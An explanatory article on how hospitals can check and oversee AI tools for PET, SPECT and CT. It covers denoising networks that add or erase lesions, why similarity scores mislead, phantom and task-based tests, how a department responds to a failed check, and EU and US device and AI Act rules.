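If the tracer spread evenly through the body, the SUV would be about 1 everywhere. Suppose a 70 kg patient receives 210,000 kilobecquerels (kBq, a unit of radioactivity), or 3 kBq per gram of body weight. A lesion with 15 kBq per ml then has an SUV of 5. If someone types 90 kg instead of 70, the SUV rises to 6.4 even though the scan is correct. The liver's average SUV on FDG scans is usually about 2, so it can be used as a rough check.

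PET and SPECT images are noisy because the scanner records relatively few counts, and the random variation in a count is about its square root. Suppose a patch of healthy tissue gives 1,000 counts on average, with a variation of about 32, and a small lesion adds 300, more than nine times the noise. At a tenth of the dose, the patch gives 100 counts with a variation of 10, and the lesion adds 30, only three times the noise. *External phantom-based validation of a deep-learning network trained for upscaling* (Braune, Hosch and colleagues, 2025) uses a common rule that an object is visible if its signal is at least five times the noise. At the low dose, about 20 in 10,000 healthy patches would look as bright as this lesion by chance.

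A bright spot can also be normal. The brain, heart and bladder usually look bright on FDG scans, and so does inflamed tissue. Other tracers make other healthy organs look bright.

Deep learning may also have altered the image before anyone reads it. Many groups train networks to make a fast or low-dose scan look like a standard one, a process called denoising. If such a network erases a lesion, the radiologist and the diagnostic tool may both miss it, and their agreement will seem to confirm that there is no lesion.

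### Three tools for PET/CT scans

The project that Holm and colleagues describe used three tools on FDG PET/CT scans of lung cancer patients.

| Tool | What it returns | How a clinician can check one output |
|---|---|---|
| MOOSE | Outlines of healthy organs, drawn on the CT | Lay the outlines over the CT, then over the PET |
| LION | Outlines of lesions, drawn on the PET | Examine each outlined spot on both scans, and search the rest of the PET for missed lesions |
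| Cachexia classifier | One of three stages of cachexia | Check the measurements that went into it, the explanation and the patient's weight history |

MOOSE is the easiest to check, but an organ outline that fits the CT can still be wrong for the PET. The patient breathes during the scan, so organs near the diaphragm can lie in slightly different places on the two images. If the software measures tracer uptake inside the CT outline, it may include uptake from a neighbouring organ.

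LION has a harder task because lesions vary in size, shape and location, and because it has to distinguish them from healthy tissue with high uptake. Its developers trained it on FDG scans and on scans with a PSMA tracer, which attaches to a protein on prostate cancer cells but also collects in the salivary glands and kidneys. A model trained only on FDG scans would probably outline healthy salivary glands as tumours on a PSMA scan, so a department needs accuracy figures for each tracer it uses. Holm and colleagues consider documented accuracy sufficient for both outlining tools, but users of LION still wanted it to highlight regions of low confidence, such as inflamed tissue that might not be tumour.

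The cachexia classifier is not yet good enough for clinical use. It works from a list of measurements that includes the average SUV and the volume of organs without visible cancer, along with demographic data and available blood results. The project explains its predictions with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the measurements.

These explanations depend on the outlines. Suppose an adrenal gland of 5 ml has an SUV of 1.5, but the outline misses 1 ml of it and includes 1 ml of the neighbouring kidney, which has an SUV of 10. The average SUV inside the outline rises to 3.2. The Shapley values might then correctly show that high measured adrenal uptake raised the predicted risk, although the gland's true uptake is normal. A clinician can catch this error by checking the outline of any organ ranked highly in the explanation.

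Differences between hospitals are harder to see in one patient. The three European sites in the project used different scanning protocols and recorded patient information and diet differently. Holm and colleagues report that this limited their ability to identify precise metabolic patterns of early cachexia. For example, if one site's scans gave higher liver values and that site also contributed more patients with cachexia, the model could use liver uptake as a proxy for the site. Liver uptake would then have a large Shapley value, which a clinician could easily mistake for a biological effect. The project also divides each organ's uptake by the uptake in the aorta. This cancels errors that affect the whole scan equally, such as a wrong body weight, but not protocol differences that affect some organs more than others.

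Cancer severity could be a similar confounder. In the underlying study, *Detection of cancer‐associated cachexia in lung cancer patients*, patients who were developing cachexia more often had advanced tumours, so a model could separate them from other patients partly by the effects of advanced cancer.

A related model for head and neck cancer had an AUROC of 0.76 at its home hospital in Vienna but 0.53, close to chance, on scans from a second source, according to *Systemic Metabolic and Volumetric Assessment via Whole-Body [18F]FDG-PET/CT*. Its most important measurements included body mass index, pancreas volume, and uptake in the lungs and adrenal glands. The software can list each measurement's contribution in equal detail for patients from either source, so the explanation does not show that predictions for the second source are close to chance.

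### Lesions that software invents or erases

*DREAM* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on AI-generated images in nuclear medicine, gives examples of realistic but false findings. Denoising added false lesions to a PET scan. Attenuation correction without a CT produced a false abnormality in a brain scan. A PET image generated from an MRI scan showed too much glucose uptake in a part of the brain where low uptake can be a sign of Alzheimer's disease. Xia and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and give no failure rates, so the examples don't show how often such errors happen.

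They define a hallucination as a realistic abnormality or artefact that is false when compared with a reference scan. The definition excludes lesions that the software erases, which they class as general errors. A vendor could therefore truthfully report few hallucinations for a product that removes many tumours. The two categories also overlap in heart scans, where disease appears as an area with too little tracer. Software that adds activity there creates a false appearance of healthy tissue and erases a defect at the same time.

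Denoising can create false findings because many different full-dose images are consistent with the same noisy scan, and which one the network produces depends on the patients in its training data. If many of those patients had liver lesions, the network may turn a random bright patch in the liver into a lesion. Xia and colleagues also warn that a model trained mainly on healthy people may produce false features in patients with rare diseases. In one of their examples, a network trained on data from three institutions produced fewer false findings than one trained on data from a single institution.

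The clarity of an image does not show that it is accurate. When Xia and colleagues compared two denoising models on the same low-count PET scan, the one that produced sharper anatomy also produced more false content. It was a diffusion model, so a developer can rerun it with different starting noise. A lesion that appears in only some runs is suspect, but one that appears in every run may still be false, because a bias in the training data affects all the runs.

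Researchers can measure false content in a generated image with a hallucination index, which compares the image's distribution of pixel values with that of a reference image at a matching noise level. Xia and colleagues caution that nobody knows what value of the index is clinically unacceptable. The index also requires a full-dose scan of the same patient, which a department doesn't have if it gave only a low dose. Without a reference, even experts may accept a realistic false lesion.

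### Why similarity scores can mislead

Developers usually evaluate denoising by comparing the denoised image with the full-dose image. The root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical difference between corresponding pixels, so lower is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. In *Investigating the limited performance of a deep-learning-based SPECT denoising approach*, Yu, Rahman and Jha (2022) tested whether improvements in these scores also make lesions easier to detect.

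The study simulated two-dimensional SPECT images with a fifth of the normal counts. Half contained a round bright spot 10 to 30 mm wide. A model observer, a program designed to imitate how people detect faint objects, then judged whether each image contained a spot.

| Measure | Before denoising | After denoising |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE (lower is better) | 0.0562 | 0.0302 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.4017 | 0.7743 |
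| AUROC for detecting the spot | 0.8050 | 0.6645 |

Both similarity scores improved greatly, while detection became much worse. This can happen because lesions are so small. A 10 mm lesion covers about 5 of the 16,384 pixels in these images, so erasing it barely changes an average over all pixels, while smoothing the background improves thousands of them. At the highest contrast, detection fell less for larger lesions, which suggests that the network was blurring fine detail.

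Yu, Rahman and colleagues (2023) found a less dramatic result in a more realistic simulation, reported in *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods*. They created 4,800 virtual patients with varied bodies and hearts and simulated SPECT scans of blood flow in the heart muscle. Half the patients had a defect, an area with reduced flow. At doses from 5% to 20% of normal, denoising significantly improved both similarity scores but made no statistically significant difference to the detection of defects. In the abstract, they state more strongly that detection was often degraded. In some sample images, the network had erased a real defect that was still visible before denoising, and in others it had created a defect in a healthy heart.

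The researchers also worked out why smoother images didn't help. The model observer reduces each image to a short list of features. Its ability to detect a defect depends on the average difference $\Delta v$ between the features of images with and without a defect, and on the covariance $K$ of those features:

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \Delta v^{\top} K^{-1} \Delta v$$

With a single feature, this signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the difference divided by the noise. If a defect lowers the feature by 10 units and the noise is 5 units, the SNR is 2. If denoising then halves the noise to 2.5 but shrinks the difference to 4, the SNR falls to 1.6. The image looks cleaner, but the AUROC drops from about 0.92 to 0.87 if the values follow bell curves. In the simulation, denoising also reduced both the noise and the contrast of the defects.

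In these simulations, Yu and colleagues tested one common type of denoising network, trained to minimise the average squared pixel error, and they explicitly avoid concluding that all denoising is useless. In *A task-specific deep-learning-based denoising approach for myocardial perfusion SPECT* (2023), a network trained to preserve the features needed for detection significantly improved a model observer's detection of heart defects at 12.5% and 6.25% of the normal dose, while a version trained only on pixel error tended to wash out the defects.

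### Tests with phantoms and patients

A phantom is an object that staff fill with known amounts of tracer, so the correct image is known. Braune and colleagues used one with six spheres, 10 to 37 mm in diameter, to test a network that makes PET scans of about 30 seconds look like standard ones. They scanned the phantom at two contrasts, with and without gel packs that imitated an obese patient, and reconstructed images from 5 to 900 seconds of data.

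The network removed noise well from very short scans. It measured the largest sphere accurately but strongly underestimated the SUV in spheres of 17 mm or less. When counts or contrast were very low, it could miss spheres of 13 mm or less. A conventional smoothing filter gave poorer images but distorted the SUVs less. On scans with very high counts, the network increased the noise.

An earlier test of the same network on patients fits these results. Readers found 79% of the lesions on the AI-enhanced scans, and the missed ones were faint and about 1 ml in volume. A sphere of that size is about 12 mm wide, within the range where the phantom test also showed misses. Smaller reductions in counts may be safer. Braune and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a commercial product recovered lesion SUVs from scans with half the usual counts.

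The size effect can make follow-up scans misleading. If a 15 mm tumour has an SUV of 5 and the hospital introduces a denoising network that lowers SUVs to 60% of the true value at that size, the next scan will show an SUV of 3. This could look like a response to treatment although the tumour hasn't changed.

Denoising can also make readers more confident without changing what they find. In *Lung lesion detectability on images* (Faist, Gnesin and colleagues, 2025), two physicians rated 141 lung lesions in 49 patients on PET images with progressively fewer counts, and a third settled disagreements. With full counts, they rated 66% of the lesions as positive or probably positive. With 1% of the counts, this fell to 33.3%, with or without denoising. Without denoising, the share of uncertain ratings rose from 23% to 43%, which was an appropriate warning. Denoising removed this warning by keeping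 the share roughly stable.

Denoising helped somewhat at milder count reductions. With denoising, the share of positive ratings differed significantly from the full-count result only at 5% of the counts, whereas without it the share already differed at 10%. The readers rated only lesions visible on CT, so the study couldn't measure how often the network produced false lesions elsewhere.

Comparisons between processed and standard scans also need an estimate of how consistently readers interpret the same scan. In *An AI-Based Solution for Denoising Fast-Acquisition [18F]FDG PET*, readers found 70% of the lesions from a standard scan on a denoised 20-second version and 68% on a 30-second version. When they reread the standard scan itself, they found only 80% of the lesions from their first reading. Most of the apparent misses may therefore come from ordinary variation between readings. However,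 27% of the lesions they marked on the 20-second version were absent from the first reading, compared with 10% in the repeat reading. Some of these extra lesions may have been artifacts introduced by the network, and others real lesions that the readers had overlooked.

### Correcting for attenuation without a CT

Some scanners have no CT, and skipping the CT scan also reduces the radiation dose. Networks can estimate the attenuation correction from the tracer image itself. In *Attenuation Correction of Long Axial Field-of-View Positron Emission Tomography*, a network generated an artificial CT from the PET data, and the average error in organ uptake was 1.2%. This approach also avoids the mismatch caused by the patient breathing between the CT and PET scans.

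But small lesions have little effect on an organ's average SUV. Removing a 1 ml lesion with an SUV of 8 from a 1,500 ml liver with an SUV of 2 lowers the liver's average by about 0.2%. Yu and colleagues (2023) cite a clinical study of FDG scans in which correction without a CT produced images similar to the standard ones by the usual scores, yet blurred or removed some lesions and created false patterns of low uptake.

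Detection tests can also support the newer method. *CTLESS* describes a network that corrects heart SPECT scans without a CT scan. In a retrospective study of patients, a model observer detected defects about as well with this correction as with the CT-based one, within a margin of 5% of AUROC, and the result held on two scanners. All the data came from one centre and no human readers took part, so the network still needs testing at other hospitals and with clinicians.

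### Nuclear medicine guidance

The Society of Nuclear Medicine and Molecular Imaging held a summit on AI in 2022. The summit report, *Issues and Challenges in Applications of Artificial Intelligence to Nuclear Medicine* (Rahmim, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2022), recommends judging AI by its performance on clinical tasks. It also calls for models, including those that generate images, to report their uncertainty, and for clear guidance on what to do when a physician and an algorithm disagree. It suggests providing explanations for some uses, such as predicting patient outcomes, but warns that an explanation can persuade a physician to follow wrong advice.

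The society's RELAINCE guidelines for such evaluations distinguish proof of concept, technical performance on a specific task, clinical performance, and effectiveness after deployment. Each study should end in a measurable claim. The claim for CTLESS, for example, names the task, the type of data, the observer and the margin of error. A department can compare each of these with its own use. A claim about heart defects on SPECT does not support using the same method to find tumours.

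Good evaluations are harder to run in nuclear medicine than in radiology generally. Rahmim and colleagues note that hospitals acquire far fewer of these scans, and that low resolution and high noise make it difficult to establish the correct answer. In 2025, Xia and colleagues knew of no public collection of nuclear medicine images with expert labels for hallucinations.

### Checks a department can use

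| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The image before AI processing | A lesion that appears only after processing, or disappears | Lesions too faint to see in the noise |
| The CT | A nodule or enlarged lymph node at the site of a bright spot, or a normal organ that explains it | Cancers that haven't changed the anatomy, and errors from breathing |
| A phantom scan | Wrong SUVs, and the smallest object that survives processing | Errors that depend on real anatomy or disease |
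| Task-based evaluation | Whether readers find more or fewer lesions on average | Whether this patient's image is correct |

The unprocessed image is the best check on a single scan because it contains everything the scanner recorded about that patient. The department has to set up its system to keep both the processed and unprocessed versions and label them clearly. For CT-free attenuation correction, the radiologist can compare the corrected image with the uncorrected one, which makes deep organs look too faint but contains none of the network's additions. If a spot is visible only in the processed version and has no match on CT, the radiologist should treat it as unconfirmed. The radiologist should also re-examine any faint spot that disappears after processing. At very low doses, both versions may be inconclusive, because random noise can look like a lesion and hide a real one.

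Phantom scans can also help detect performance drift. Rahmim and colleagues call for continuing maintenance to detect drift caused by changes in patients or scanning protocols. A phantom with the same filling and scan settings should give the same result every time, so a change in its measured SUVs suggests a change in the scanner, the software or the preparation. Staff can repeat the scan after every software update and compare the SUVs in the smallest spheres, where Braune and colleagues found the largest errors. Phantom scans can't detect changes in the patients, such as a rise in inflammatory disease that makes LION outline more healthy tissue as tumour.

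## What to do when a check fails

A failed check can point to a problem with one output, with the file the tool received, or with the tool itself. A radiologist can deal with a doubtful output in minutes. Suspected manipulation of the file needs security staff the same day, and a suspected decline in the tool's performance may take weeks to confirm. In every case, the department should settle the patient's diagnosis before looking for the cause of the error.

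### One doubtful output

If the scan was unsuitable for the tool, the clinician should ignore the output and read the scan as if the tool had never run, because there is no sound way to give the output partial weight.

If the scan was suitable but the clinician disagrees with the output, the output still counts as evidence, particularly for a junior reader. The best next step is to ask a second reader who hasn't seen the output. If the image is the problem, for example because the patient moved, a second reader will struggle too, so a repeat scan or a different test is more useful.

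The clinician should record the disagreement and later add the final diagnosis. A list of disagreements can't give an error rate by itself, because it leaves out the scans on which the tool and the reader agreed. The department also needs the total number of scans from the tool's automatic log.

### A suspected manipulated scan

Staff should first save an exact copy of the file the tool received, before anyone resends, compresses or deletes it. They should then quickly fetch the original from the scanner, since scanners often delete old images to make room for new ones. If the pixels in the two files differ and no routine processing explains the difference, the department should alert security staff and stop any automatic decisions based on scans sent by the same route.

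Meanwhile, the radiologist can report from the original scan on the scanner. If it is gone, the patient may need another scan. Security staff have to find out which other patients' files passed through the same point, because an intruder who altered one scan could have altered more. In the EU, altering patient data can also count as a personal data breach, which a hospital normally has to report to the data protection authority within 72 hours.

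### A suspected decline

An alarm on a monitoring chart, or a run of recorded misses, justifies checking a sample of recent outputs against diagnoses made without the tool. Meanwhile, the department can restrict the tool instead of switching it off. If the errors come from one new scanner, for example, the tool can keep running on the others.

Suspending the tool is safer when its errors are serious or have no clear pattern, but doing so has drawbacks. If the tool sorts the queue, urgent scans no longer move to the front. If it dismisses mammograms without a radiologist, the hospital immediately needs readers for every mammogram and may also have to check those the tool already dismissed.

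Suppose a department does 500 head CTs a month, 5% of which show a bleed, and its bleed detector's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% three months ago. The tool has since missed about 15 bleeds instead of the expected 7 or 8, and those 15 are spread among roughly 1,370 negative outputs. Radiologists will already have reported some of them. A sensible review starts with the scanner or patient group where the misses cluster, and with patients whose treatment could still change.

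The vendor needs the version number, the dates and examples of the errors. The department should ask whether other hospitals have reported the same problem and whether the vendor changed anything. Before using the tool again, the department should test the repaired version on stored local scans with confirmed diagnoses, which the vendor must not have used for the repair. If this version finds 90 of 100 bleeds, its true sensitivity is probably between 83% and 94%. A silent trial on current patients can then reveal problems that don't appear in the stored scans.

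Some tools won't pass their checks and may have to be retired. In *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology*, Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025) treat retirement as a normal stage in a tool's life. They point out that when a tool is retired, the hospital has to deal safely with the patient data stored in it and end the vendor's access to new data.

### A negative head CT that the radiologist doubts

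Suppose a 74-year-old who takes blood thinners has fallen, and the tool returns "no bleed". Before opening the output, the radiologist wrote down that she saw a thin bright rim under the skull. She puts the chance of a subdural bleed at 60%.

If the tool detects 90% of such bleeds, with a specificity of 95%, its negative output lowers that probability to 14%. If it detects only half of the bleeds this thin, the probability falls only to 44%. She probably doesn't know which sensitivity applies, since vendors rarely report it by thickness. But even 14% is too high to send this patient home, so she doesn't need to know yet. She asks a colleague who hasn't seen the output, who is also unsure, and they repeat the CT six hours later. The rim has grown, which confirms the bleed.

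One such miss is weak evidence about the tool's performance. With 25 bleeds a month and a sensitivity of 90%, the tool has a 93% chance of missing at least one in any month. Whether the miss needs a wider review depends on its circumstances.

| What the department finds | What it suggests | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A thin bleed, with nothing else unusual | An ordinary error | Record it |
| The tool never analysed the scan, or analysed the wrong images | A routing fault that probably affects other patients | Check every scan since the fault began |
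| A large, obvious bleed | A serious malfunction, or an altered file | Compare the file with the original and notify the vendor the same day |
| A software update or new scanner shortly before | A possible decline | Verify a sample from after the change |
| Several earlier misses of the same kind | A weakness in one group of patients | Verify that group, and stop using negative outputs there |
| Harm to the patient | Possibly a reportable incident | Start the reporting procedure, even if the error was an ordinary one |

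The failure in the second row is easy to overlook because on many worklists a scan the tool never read looks the same as a scan without a bleed. For the fifth row, Stogiannos and colleagues suggest looking first at the type and number of bleeds and at earlier brain surgery, citing head CT research in which accuracy depended on these factors.

### European rules for medical devices

In late 2026, the EU still regulates diagnostic tools mainly under its general rules for medical devices. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the manufacturer must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if the patient died or unexpectedly suffered serious harm. The regulation requires member states to encourage clinicians to report incidents, but it doesn't oblige hospitals to do so, though national law may.

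The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance on AI incidents that the definition of an incident includes a deterioration in a device's performance. In principle, this covers performance drift, which does not count as an adverse event in the FDA's database. An ordinary miss is harder to classify, because a tool with a stated sensitivity of 90% is working as described when it misses one bleed in ten. A single miss may therefore not be a malfunction. The manufacturer is usually the first to decide whether it is, and depends on hospitals to report misses.

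### When the AI Act applies to diagnostic tools

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most diagnostic software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed those duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, and until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment. The Omnibus moved only machinery out of the direct high-risk regime, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) confirms that medical devices stay in it.

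A tool on the market before 2 August 2028 stays exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Many tools now in use could therefore remain exempt for years. This may also discourage repairs, because a vendor that retrains a model to correct a decline in performance could lose the exemption if the retraining counts as a significant change.

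Once its duties apply, *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, will require a hospital to assign trained people with the authority to oversee the tool, to monitor the tool according to the vendor's instructions, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that normal use of the tool presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay. The vendor must design the tool so that people can oversee it.

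Serious errors will mostly still be handled under the device rules. The AI Act limits incident reports on medical devices to one category (activeMind.legal, *Article 73*), which Taylor Wessing (2025) identifies as breaches of fundamental rights. A missed bleed would rarely qualify. Taylor Wessing also summarises two points from the draft guidance that are sensible for any department: a hospital should inform the vendor of a serious incident within 24 hours, and nobody should alter the system in a way that could hinder the investigation until the authorities have been informed. Installing the vendor's fix too early could destroy evidence of what went wrong.

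By August 2027 the Commission must specify which of these duties can be limited where the device rules protect patients equally well. The Omnibus allows this for the vendor's duties on logging and oversight but not for the hospital's duties under Article 26, which would remain. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

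### American rules

US law requires a hospital to tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days if a device may have caused or contributed to a death. The hospital must report a serious injury to the manufacturer within the same time. Manufacturers have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals can choose whether to report malfunctions that harmed nobody, so the FDA may never learn of a decline in performance that a department catches early.

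Under the FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, a vendor describes which changes it intends to make to the algorithm, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the vendor can make those changes without a new application. This lets the vendor correct a decline in performance faster, but a hospital can receive a changed model that the FDA has not reviewed separately. A department should ask whether its tool has such a plan and run its own stored test cases after each update.

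Monitoring in routine use is less settled. Stogiannos and colleagues write that the FDA's lifecycle approach requires real-world monitoring of diagnostic software. But in May 2026 Stanford HAI was still urging policymakers to consider making vendors provide for monitoring as a condition of deployment, which suggests that no general requirement was in place. Stogiannos and colleagues also report that vendors don't always do the surveillance experts recommend.

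| Duty | Who | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU: report serious incidents to the authorities | Manufacturer | In force |
| EU: support staff's understanding of AI | Manufacturer and hospital | In force, with no set level of knowledge |
| EU: design the tool for logging and human oversight | Manufacturer | From 2 August 2028, with exemptions for older tools |
| EU: assign overseers, monitor, keep logs, suspend a risky tool | Hospital | From 2 August 2028, with exemptions for older tools |
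| US: report deaths and serious injuries | Hospital and manufacturer | In force |
| US: report dangerous malfunctions | Manufacturer | In force |

### Duties that a clinician cannot fully carry out

Several of these duties depend on a check that cannot be done with many products. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies and interpret the output correctly. A closed product that returns only "no bleed" gives a radiologist almost nothing to interpret, yet it may satisfy the rule's wording, which requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate".

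The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. But awareness is a weak safeguard, since even physicians trained in AI have followed wrong advice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to verify that such oversight works. For a diagnostic tool, the obvious test is to give readers some scans with outputs known to be wrong and count how many of those outputs they reject.

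Hospitals have a duty to suspend a risky tool, but they can do so only once they recognise the risk. A small hospital may need years to confirm a decline in performance. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for some diseases. In breast screening, a missed cancer may appear two years after the negative output, when a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the record.

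The American reporting duty has a similar gap. A hospital has to judge whether the tool may have contributed to an injury, but if the tool and the radiologist both missed a bleed, the hospital can tell whether the output influenced her only if she recorded her own reading before opening it.

A hospital can close some of these gaps with a contract that requires the vendor to show scores, announce every update, export the logs and provide accuracy figures for particular scanners and patient groups.

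### Liability for following or overruling a tool

The best evidence on liability comes from experiments with mock jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer described a case to about 2,000 US adults in which a patient was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice. When the system recommended standard care, jurors judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably. When it recommended unusual care, jurors did not similarly favour doctors who rejected the advice.

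In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), jurors considered cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to find against the radiologist if the AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too.

This gives radiologists a reason to follow up marks they consider false, as two readers in the aneurysm study said they would, and so could increase unnecessary tests. Neither experiment shows how a real court would decide, particularly outside the United States, where juries rarely hear such cases. A dated note explaining why the radiologist rejected the output would at least show that she considered it.

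### Accreditation and registries

Professional bodies can help hospitals that are too small to monitor a tool alone. Stanford HAI reports that the American College of Radiology has begun developing an accreditation process for AI in radiology and argues that real-time monitoring should be part of it. Stanford HAI also suggests that an independent body oversee monitoring, because vendors are reluctant to reveal how their models work.

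The College also runs a registry, Assess-AI, which collects tools' outputs and compares them with radiologists' reports. The pooled results can show a hospital that its tool disagrees with radiologists more often than the same product does elsewhere, long before the hospital could confirm a problem from its own cases. Unusually high agreement is harder to interpret, because the radiologists may have seen the output before they wrote their reports.
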